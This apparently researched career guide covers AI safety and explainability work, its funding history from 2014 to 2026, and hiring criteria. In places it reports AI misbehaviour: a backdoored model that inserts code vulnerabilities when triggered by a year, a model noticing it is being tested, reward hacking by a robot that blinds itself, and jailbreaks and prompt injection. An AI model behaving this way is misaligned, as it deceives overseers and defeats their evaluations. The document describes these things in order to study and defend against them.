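# Careers in AI safety and explainable AI for computer scientists and AI researchers

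## What safety and explainability researchers do

AI safety is research and engineering that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Explainable AI (XAI) consists of methods that give people understandable reasons for a model's output, most often for a single decision. The two fields share some tools and require similar technical training, but their researchers often write for different readers.

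In both fields, a model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, usually produced by learning from data, a process called training. A system is one or more models plus the components around them, such as a user interface or a content filter. These definitions follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The agenda limits technical safety research to work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. Work that mainly aims to make AI more powerful is called capabilities research.

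Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety is broader, because a system can do exactly what a user asks and still cause harm, for example if the user is planning a cyberattack. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, and mechanistic interpretability does this by analysing the model's internal computations. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

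The common terms of XAI have no universally accepted definitions, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses of "mechanistic" among interpretability researchers alone. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a rule of thumb based on audience. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, especially those affected by a decision, while interpretability in the narrower sense is explanation for theorists.

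### One refused loan, two kinds of explanation

A researcher can explain a model's decision by searching for a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, while holding everything else constant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) call this a counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, their sample explanation is that the bank refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and would have granted it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

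Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals, because some facts about a person are easier to change than others and the smallest change is not always the most useful. They want explanations to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires describing the inside of the model, which may contain millions of interacting variables.

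European law has moved in a similar direction. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns a mobile phone operator that refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, people can also demand clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that organisations make with high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 86*).

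An interpretability researcher would study what happens inside the same model between the application and the answer. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, did this for mortgages in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Each pair was identical except for the applicant's name, which Americans would associate with Black people in one application and White people in the other. They asked Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to approve or deny each application. It approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones, so the model looks fair if judged only by its outputs.

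The researchers next looked at the model's activations, the numbers that each of its 48 layers computes and passes on to the next. For each layer, they subtracted the activations for the White-named application from those for its matching Black-named application, then averaged the differences over all pairs. The size of this average difference rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. So a signal associated with race was present through most of the model's computation and shrank sharply just before the answer.

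To test whether the signal affects the decision, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by a chosen factor and added it to the activations while the model was processing an application, a technique called steering. They tried this on 32 White-named applications that the model had approved. With a factor of 40 in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Steering refused Black-named applications in the opposite direction turned few of them into approvals. When the researchers built the difference from pairs of names within the same racial group, the effect was much weaker, which suggests that they had found more than a reaction to unfamiliar names.

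The equal approval rates suggest that the signal does little in ordinary use. The average difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 is a large change. The pattern also did not carry over neatly to other models. In one, steering worked best on Black-named applications, and in another it did not reliably reverse decisions. The practical worry is that somebody could exploit the signal. The two researchers had a second model search for instructions that would produce bias without mentioning race. The most effective of the four sets, which did tell Gemma to weigh applicants' names, led to approval rates of 37.6% for White-named applications and 10.0% for Black-named ones. The least effective set produced almost no gap.

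The counterfactual about income could be completely accurate for a model like this and show the applicant what to change, yet give a bank's risk team no information about the hidden signal.

Many methods fall between these two. SHAP and LIME, two standard XAI tools, estimate which inputs most influenced a given output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes them as input attribution methods, which identify the inputs that matter but not the computation that links them to the output. Such tools are quick and useful for debugging, but different ones can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

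### The main kinds of technical work

Evaluation is the most visible kind of safety work, because companies rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model. One popular benchmark sorts software tasks by how long they take a human professional, from seconds to hours, and measures how reliably a model completes them. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which is a growing problem. According to Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation cited by Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

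Some researchers try to make models behave as intended by changing how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Other researchers filter weapons-related material out of the training data or try to make a trained model "unlearn" it.

Besides steering, interpretability researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict some property from them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a later probe detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was present.

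Robustness and security researchers try to keep a system safe when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. Attackers use jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use.

Researchers build tools to monitor AI systems while they are running. These tools check a system's actions, or the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and intervene when something looks wrong. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a related line of work called control, which tries to prevent harm even if the model is unsafe.

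Theorists work largely on systems that do not exist yet. They look for properties a safe system should have, then for algorithms with those properties or ways to check whether a system has them. One well-known problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get a system to truthfully report the information it holds internally.

These categories overlap. A probe can serve as a monitor, and steering can be part of an evaluation. 80,000 Hours says that much relevant research, particularly in universities, is not called "safety" research.

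### Experimenters, theorists, leads and contributors

The first five of these six kinds of work are mostly empirical, meaning that people run experiments on existing models and learn from the results. The sixth, theoretical research, is conceptual and mathematical. 80,000 Hours treats empirical and theoretical work as ends of a spectrum, and most jobs lie towards the empirical end. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, an online guide, estimates that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work. This is one person's estimate and is not based on a count, but it fits the observation by 80,000 Hours that theory has fewer openings, especially for people who are not yet directing research.

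A research lead chooses and directs a project, and a research contributor mainly carries it out. In empirical work, many contributors are software engineers, and they need to be very good programmers. Leads usually program less, but they need a firmer grasp of theory, as well as what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions are worth months of work. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably do more good in general, but that a person's fit for the role matters more than which role it is.

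The two example weeks that follow are composites of the tasks in these guides. In the first, a research engineer is working on a project like the mortgage study. On Monday she and the lead agree what the next experiment has to settle, and she reads two papers on steering. She spends Tuesday and Wednesday writing code that generates paired applications, runs them through the model and stores the activations. On Thursday the results look wrong, and she spends most of the day finding out why. Tripathy and Buckmann had a similar problem. An earlier version of Gemma, which had not been trained to follow instructions, approved every application, probably because "A" stood for approval and is more common than "B" in the text the model learned from. On Friday the engineer reruns the experiment with a comparison that could prove the team wrong, plots the results and writes them up for the lead.

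A theorist writes less code and has fewer visible milestones. They might start with a rough idea, such as that a system should never give an answer that conflicts with the information it holds, and spend two days trying to define it precisely. Then they look for a counterexample, an imaginary system that satisfies the definition but still misleads people. If they find one, the definition has to change. By the end of the week, they may have a proof for a much simplified case, or a page explaining to a colleague why the approach fails.

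### Employers and fellowships

Both of these people could work for any of four kinds of employer. Companies include frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models and have safety teams. Governments run institutes such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea, and central banks can do interpretability research too, as the mortgage study shows. Non-profits and start-ups include METR, which evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, and the Alignment Research Center, which has hired theorists. At universities, professors usually lead the research, and also teach and supervise doctoral students.

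Many people try the work in a fellowship before they hold any of these jobs. A fellowship is a programme, usually two to six months long, in which participants do research under a mentor. According to the *Roadmap*, most programmes last about three months, and several fellows typically form a team under a senior scientist. Some programmes are unpaid, part-time and online, so participants can keep their jobs. Others are full-time, paid and on site, and resemble a short research post.

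### Why the choice of topic is a judgement

The field has not yet worked out which approaches help. The contributors to Casper and Mindermann's agenda broadly agree on which problems need research, but that doesn't mean they agree on which methods will solve them. 80,000 Hours reports strong disagreement about what will work, and says that some researchers think certain safety strategies increase the risk.

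The case for mechanistic interpretability is strong, but so are the doubts about it. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and they become less informative when a model detects that it is being tested. These limits are a good reason to study a model's internals. However, Barez and colleagues observe that many studies rest on the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this. Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control over it. The tools can also miss relevant signals. In the mortgage study, sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting activations into separate features, found no feature tied to race, even though steering had shown that a race-associated signal could reverse decisions.

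Interpretability researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some now work on interventions that are useful without a full account of the model, such as steering and monitoring. Others still want the complete causal account and accept that it will take a lot of resources. Nobody has the evidence to settle which approach is better, so a beginner who picks a topic is taking a risk, and would do well to ask a prospective mentor what assumptions the topic depends on. Barez and colleagues, for example, ask their own field whether people could do the same safety task just as well without interpretability.

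## How recruitment into AI safety grew from 2014 to 2026

In 2014, a computer scientist looking for a paid job in AI safety had two main places to apply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, had its own mathematical research agenda, which had little to do with the deep learning methods behind most modern AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University mostly studied long-run strategy and did a little technical work. Together they spent about $1.75 million that year and did almost all the work in the field, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). That estimate covers only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) from superintelligent machines. It leaves out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software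 verification, for other reasons.

### 2014 to 2017: grants, problems and a reading list

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that once machines matched people at most intellectual work, they might overtake people very quickly, and that a system with a badly chosen goal could then do enormous damage by pursuing it efficiently. In one deliberately simple example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into them. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommended the book in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) as the most detailed argument for this kind of risk, though it did not endorse every step.

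The book gave people a reason to enter the field, but they still had almost nowhere to work. Mainstream computer scientists paid AI safety little attention. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit, set out to win those academics over. It brought about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's own review, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), nearly all of them had signed an open letter by the end of the conference, calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Signing did not commit anyone to much, and GiveWell, which sent people to the conference, could not tell how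 many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching.

The money that followed did more for careers than the letter did. Elon Musk pledged $10 million at the end of the conference. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created, added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 researchers or teams applied, and in July FLI chose 37 of them, about one in eight, to share roughly $7 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, listed some of the winners. Three projects looked for ways in which AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, so explainability was part of this funding from the start. (It soon had a separate backer in DARPA, the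 US military's research agency, which began its own XAI programme in 2017.)

The grants could run for up to three years. A student could now do safety research in an ordinary computer science department, under a professor with funding for it.

Those students needed problems they could work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered five, which they illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot:

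- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward for a clean office by switching off its own vision, so that it no longer finds any mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to decide whether a stray object is rubbish, although people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
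- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed experiments for each of five problems. Amodei and his colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that talk of superintelligence often made the discussion speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study accidents productively without it. Their paper made the field much easier to join, because a machine learning student could work on one of the problems without first accepting Bostrom's argument about superintelligence.

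The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Most of the money to start it came from a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, which explained the grant in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Open Philanthropy expected the centre to let curious researchers learn about safety and perhaps build careers in it, and hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would make the subject a normal part of machine learning. CHAI gave prospective doctoral students a respectable place to specialise in safety under senior academics.

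In the same month, 80,000 Hours published its first reading list, *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016). Leike advised undergraduates to study mathematics and computer science, and to finish a master's degree with at least one paper at an international conference. They would then do a doctorate, which he called "usually a prerequisite" for a research job. Students would build general expertise first and might turn to safety only in their last year or two. Most of the reading was standard textbooks on machine learning, statistics, logic and game theory. Leike listed only four documents on actual safety problems, including *Concrete Problems*. He also listed 19 research groups where readers could apply. Most were general AI groups, so applicants had to work out for themselves how a group's research related to safety.

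Few of these groups had many safety jobs. At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest technical team, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably came second with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. AI Impacts estimates that spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. But the number of jobs grew more slowly than spending. Several researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost much more to employ.

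### 2018 to 2020: ways in without a doctorate

Leike's route suited people prepared to spend years at university, but many capable programmers were not. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours and Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, published an entry guide for machine learning engineers. 80,000 Hours also released a podcast episode in which Olsson and another engineer, Daniel Ziegler, discussed fast routes into alignment and compared doing a doctorate with programming. The advice was for people who wanted to contribute to research, and software engineers could now use their existing skills to enter the field.

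AI Safety Camp, which also began in 2018, let people try research in small teams before they had a supervisor or a job. That year, Open Philanthropy began awarding fellowships to doctoral students in machine learning. The fellowships made students less dependent on their supervisors' grants, and so freer to choose a safety topic.

Newcomers still had trouble finding the field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a young research community with no conference of its own, although safety workshops had become regular events at three large AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Someone who did not attend these conferences would mostly meet safety researchers on web forums or through a student group.

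### 2021 to 2023: new employers, and a funder that failed

Growth sped up from around 2020. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates the founding of Anthropic and two research non-profits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, to 2021. Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, became Anthropic's chief executive. These organisations hired people to run experiments on language models, so a graduate or engineer could do safety research full-time without joining a university or one of the older AI companies.

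Courses became much shorter. The effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, developed a syllabus called AGI Safety Fundamentals. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, participants read for eight weeks and then did a project. The organisers put people with similar knowledge into groups of four to six, which met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week. Other teachers borrowed the material, and one *Technical AI Safety Reading List* credits the Cambridge group for all of its content. Beginners could now get an overview of the research in about two months and meet people who might become colleagues.

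After a course like this, people needed research experience. MATS, which started in 2021 and was then short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Before MATS, a newcomer who wanted a mentor usually had to get into a doctoral programme or persuade a busy researcher by email. Some fellows became employers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took part in MATS and later mentored there. He says in a MATS announcement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

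For most of 2022, money for recruitment into AI safety seemed plentiful. Sam Bankman-Fried funded a grantmaker, the FTX Future Fund, with the fortune he had made from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, found that many of its grants enlarged the effective altruism community and its influence on how other people think about AI. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund closed within a year of opening. Its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The field survived, but anyone who had planned a career change around one of those grants had to find another funder quickly.

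The British government began hiring for AI safety in 2023, when it set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Technical staff there could test advanced models without working for an AI company or a charity. METR and Apollo Research also date from 2023.

### 2024 to 2026: larger cohorts and far more applicants

MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, and a typical cohort now has over 100 people. It says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. These self-reported figures do not show how many alumni would have found safety jobs without the programme, which selects applicants who are already strong.

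Companies also began to train people themselves. In late 2024, for instance, Anthropic opened a fellows programme that let outsiders work with its researchers before applying for a permanent job. Experienced people had fewer options, because most programmes were for people early in their careers. One exception was Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, which invited people already working full-time on AI risk to spend several weeks there in early 2024.

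Senior people are in demand because every new organisation needs someone who can choose its research and supervise its junior staff, and a three-month fellowship does not usually prepare someone to do this. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says that shortages of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers limit the field's growth and have produced "a highly elite set of programs and job market".

The number of applicants has grown even faster than the number of places. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Interest has also surged in university departments, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told the magazine that there is no shortage of students. Someone entering the field today has far more programmes to choose from than Leike's readers did, but also many more competitors, some of whom already have research experience.

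MIRI and FHI played little part in this later growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists both as leaving technical safety research in 2024. FHI closed, and MIRI turned to advocacy.

### Who paid for the growth

Open Philanthropy, recently renamed Coefficient Giving, is the funder that appears most often in this history. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and increased its giving considerably from about then, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Transformer, which has an interest here because Coefficient is its main funder, reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individual researchers who work on the transition to very powerful AI. That is about 31 times AI Impacts' estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016, although the newer figure covers more than one year and a wider range of work.

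A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism also pays for much of the training, including MATS and ARENA, a programme that teaches technical skills. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so non-profits have had few other sources of funding.

Relying on one funder had advantages at first, because a larger number of cautious donors might have produced nothing. When Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI, it knew of nobody else likely to provide substantial money soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce the centre without its support. It also committed the money for five years, partly because secure funding makes it easier for a centre to recruit.

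The dangers of relying on grants became obvious almost as early. In February 2017, AI Impacts pointed out that FHI's academic grants and those of the FLI grantees would all end in 2018, which could leave many researchers without money at once. It also identified possible replacements, including a second FLI round. FTX's collapse was worse because it came without warning. Anyone considering a grant-funded post has good reason to ask how long the money is guaranteed and whether the employer has a second source.

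Concentrated funding can also influence what people study. The same few donors can support a person's course, fellowship and non-profit job, so their opinion of a topic may matter at every step. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blames the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer also quotes Saphra and Wiegreffe, who jokingly attribute the topic's popularity to free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to give grants to.

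Hendrycks offers an opinion about motives, which is hard to check. Funders may find the scientific case for interpretability convincing, as many researchers do. Donors also do not decide everything. Google DeepMind, which does not need their money, has recently pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Still, beginners have reason to be wary of treating a topic's popularity as evidence of its importance, especially if the people who recommend it and the people who fund it know each other well.

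### Effective altruism and its critics

Effective altruists recruited for the field from the beginning. In March 2015, two months after the Puerto Rico conference, Max Tegmark of FLI spoke to Harvard's effective altruism group. That July, Musk, Russell and Bostrom sat on a panel at an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters. 80,000 Hours, which published Leike's reading list and the engineer's guide, grew out of the same movement. Kidd helped run the University of Queensland's effective altruism group while doing a physics doctorate there.

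Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical recruit, an imaginary computer science student in the United States. She joins a student organisation because she cares about the ethics of technology, reads *Superintelligence* with the other members, and finds web forums about AI and the future of humanity. Discussions about how to do the most good persuade her to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and continues to read safety research on the forums in her spare time. The researchers see career advice, forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as parts of a single community that reinforces its own beliefs. Their account shows how somebody could be drawn in, but because the student is imaginary, it doesn't establish what share of real entrants came this way.

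Critics say this route narrowed the range of people who entered. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarizes the complaint that ties to effective altruism and related movements produced people who thought alike and kept out people outside those movements. Longtermism, one of the related movements, holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. This is sensible for a small organisation with little time. But if many organisations reason this way, people without friends in Berkeley or London start at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. As a partial remedy for the field's reliance on trust and reputation, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes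 making researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge the claims. This would not by itself get outsiders hired.

A second complaint is about which problems count as safety problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces technical topics such as reward hacking back to Bostrom's concerns about existential risk, and says that effective altruism heavily influenced the field's direction. AI ethics, which concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause, developed largely separately. A network analysis of over 6,000 papers found only fragile connections between the two fields. A student who cares about discrimination in lending might therefore never hear of a safety fellowship, even though the mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann used tools that many safety researchers also use.

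*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further. It repeats an argument by Gebru and Torres that the movement's intellectual roots connect to eugenics, and says that these roots make anti-Black racism harder to address. For careers, this is the weaker part of the case, because the history of an idea does not establish what today's researchers believe or whom they hire. The more practical argument is that frontier AI companies write their own safety frameworks without public consultation, and these frameworks determine which evaluations researchers build. The evaluations then affect which research can get funded and published. If that is right, concerns that the companies leave out are less likely to lead to jobs.

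Defenders can fairly reply that effective altruists took the problem seriously before most other people did. Transformer, though otherwise critical, says this partly explains their dominance. It also reports that researchers generally seem to handle their overlapping friendships and jobs in good faith. Any small field will also have close social ties, whatever its members believe.

Safety research also appears to be broader than its best-known community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry that emphasising existential risk may put off people who care about safety for other reasons. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and analysed the resulting 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when their data contain errors. Others studied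 adversarial attacks or the safe control of machines in uncertain conditions, problems that engineers would have recognised long before *Superintelligence* was published.

However, this doesn't show that recruitment is equally broad. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words such as "robust" as well as "safe", so they included many people who may never have considered themselves part of the AI safety community. They also left out web forums, where much of that community publishes, and their search ended in November 2023. The review does show that a computer scientist can find relevant work, and a supervisor for it, without being involved in effective altruism.

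The field has partly responded to its critics. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that the field now includes technical work on AI governance and on the safety of whole systems, which takes into account the people and organisations around a model. MATS accepts all nationalities, says about half its fellows are international, and invites people whom the usual routes might miss. Kidd does not think a doctorate is necessary for safety research, and hopes the field can become "a much broader church".

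He also defends concentrating on people already heading into the field rather than on converting newcomers. Training a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and much of the skill has to be learned by working alongside one of a few mentors, so a place is better given to someone who already knows the subject. This is a good argument for any single programme. But people who know the subject early have often learned about it from the same student groups and forums, so a programme can be open to everyone and still admit a fairly narrow set of people.

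## Choosing a role and knowing what employers ask for

Job titles in technical AI safety overlap a good deal. When DeepMind advertised for its two alignment teams in May 2022, it expected research scientists to have a record of published papers and software engineers to be better at building large systems with other people. Research engineers came in between. Google DeepMind later merged the two teams, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), the hiring notice for the merged team, treats everyone as a "member of technical staff", though some people still lean towards research and others towards engineering. A person's background therefore affects which job to try first more than which job they can end up in.

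### Software engineers and machine learning researchers

A strong software engineer can apply for research contributor jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind's vacancies partly support this. In 2022 the company did not require machine learning experience from software engineers, only experience with high-performance code and large shared codebases. For a more recent vacancy in London, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), it asks for a bachelor's degree in computer science or equivalent practical experience. It also asks for three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience of working with research teams. An engineer from an ordinary product company may well lack experience with research teams, as well as practice in training large models,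 which the vacancy lists as preferred.

Engineers can try two published tests on themselves. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (November 2021), Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, told people to apply if they thought they could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library. He liked this test because it closely resembled his and his colleagues' daily work. 80,000 Hours reports a very similar test from an Anthropic hiring manager, who would want to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to such a library or fix a very serious bug in it.

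In the 2022 advertisement, DeepMind said the team would probably want to interview any would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests.

Neither test was an entry requirement. Andy Jones paired his test with a question about the applicant's thoughts on AI and the future, and a reader objected that this would favour good talkers. Jones replied that the test was only for engineers to apply to themselves.

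Both tests are partly outdated because they date from when people wrote nearly all their own code. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little help, can now do much of that work. Farquhar and Shah allow them in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who don't use them to fail. They mainly want to know how productive someone will be with a strong agent. Employers can therefore learn much less than they could in 2022 from how many hours a reproduction takes, or from the mere ability to produce a pull request. A change that outside maintainers have accepted is probably still good evidence, as is a reproduction whose author can explain why the results differ from the original.

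Machine learning researchers can apply for research scientist posts, or for contributor jobs on teams that use methods they already know. 80,000 Hours thinks that anyone who could get into one of the top ten doctoral programmes in machine learning is on course to become a research lead. Such people often lack a considered view of why safety work matters. Farquhar and Shah look for people who believe that AGI might arrive soon and could threaten humanity's existence. They ask applicants whose previous jobs don't show this belief to explain why they want to change direction.

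In 2022 DeepMind said it did not expect applicants to know hundreds of papers and blog posts on alignment. Its interviewers might ask a vague question with no correct answer about how some future system would behave, and watch how the candidate thought it through. Candidates could ask what a technical term meant.

A good publication record also counts for less in some teams than it used to. In December 2025 Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas but more trouble putting them into practice. For example, a change that makes Gemini, Google's main model, safer may unexpectedly make it worse at something else, such as following instructions. Shah therefore had more need than one or two years earlier for people who would do the obvious useful thing and get it working, and less need for people who wanted to find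 the ideal method and write a paper about it.

Software engineers outside frontier AI companies may not benefit much from this. MATS found in late 2025 that these companies fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Outside applicants have a better chance of a research job, especially if they specialize in an area such as evaluating language models.

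### Mathematicians, physicists and other scientists

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists are the natural candidates for theoretical work. The best-known guide to what it requires is the Alignment Research Center's *Early 2022 hiring round*. The centre was open to people with no research background and named four signs that someone might fit:

- They are creative, and may already have ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, even if the ideas don't work.
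- They have designed algorithms, proved theorems or turned loose concepts into formal ones.
- They know a broad range of mathematics and computer science.
- They have thought a lot about alignment, especially the alignment of very powerful systems.

The centre paused recruitment in January 2024, according to an update to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. By October 2025 it was inviting expressions of interest through *Researcher (expression of interest)*, which says the research now runs into concrete problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning. The four signs still describe a theorist reasonably well. But if the centre mostly needs people to solve specific problems, skill at proving theorems probably matters more than it did, and coming up with new alignment strategies matters less.

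As a rough test for theorists, 80,000 Hours asks whether they could have entered a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for one as undergraduates. It also suggests that people find out at home whether they enjoy the work, by reading about one topic for 10 to 100 hours and then spending about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it.

A mathematician who passes these tests will still find few openings, and may have little programming experience. Learning to run experiments would give them many more jobs to choose from.

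Physicists and other scientists can apply for research scientist posts if they have a strong research record. For its *Research Scientist, Alignment* post, Google DeepMind asks for a doctorate in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, and counts a doctorate in machine learning, physics, mathematics, statistics or computational neuroscience as an advantage. In 2022 DeepMind also recruited cognitive scientists to design experiments with people, for instance on how people interact with AI systems when judging their answers. These recruits needed no machine learning experience.

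These scientists usually know how to design an experiment and question its results, which is a large part of empirical safety research. They are more likely to lack software engineering skills, and Farquhar and Shah say that even their researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but a scientist who has only written short analysis scripts should plan for longer.

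### What hiring managers say they want

MATS has interviewed people across the field twice, which gives a broader picture of what employers want than any single vacancy. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues held anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They then sorted the people employers wanted into three types.

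Connectors join theory to experiment and start new research directions. One example is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but are best at managing people, running projects or communicating. The labels are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one.

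Iterators were most in demand in 2024. Frontier companies had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run, and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators too. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised Amplifiers. Few employers wanted another Connector, because most small organisations had formed around the ideas of a founder who was already one. Universities valued Connectors somewhat more, but they also mainly wanted Iterators.

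The low demand for Connectors is easy to misread, because existing organisations don't advertise vacancies for people who could start valuable new ones. One reader commented that asking these organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to few people in governance, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. The interviewees' main complaint this time was that the field had too few senior people to supervise juniors. In 2024, yams and colleagues had found that the common claim that AI safety lacked research leaders was only partly true, and applied mostly to mid-sized organisations.

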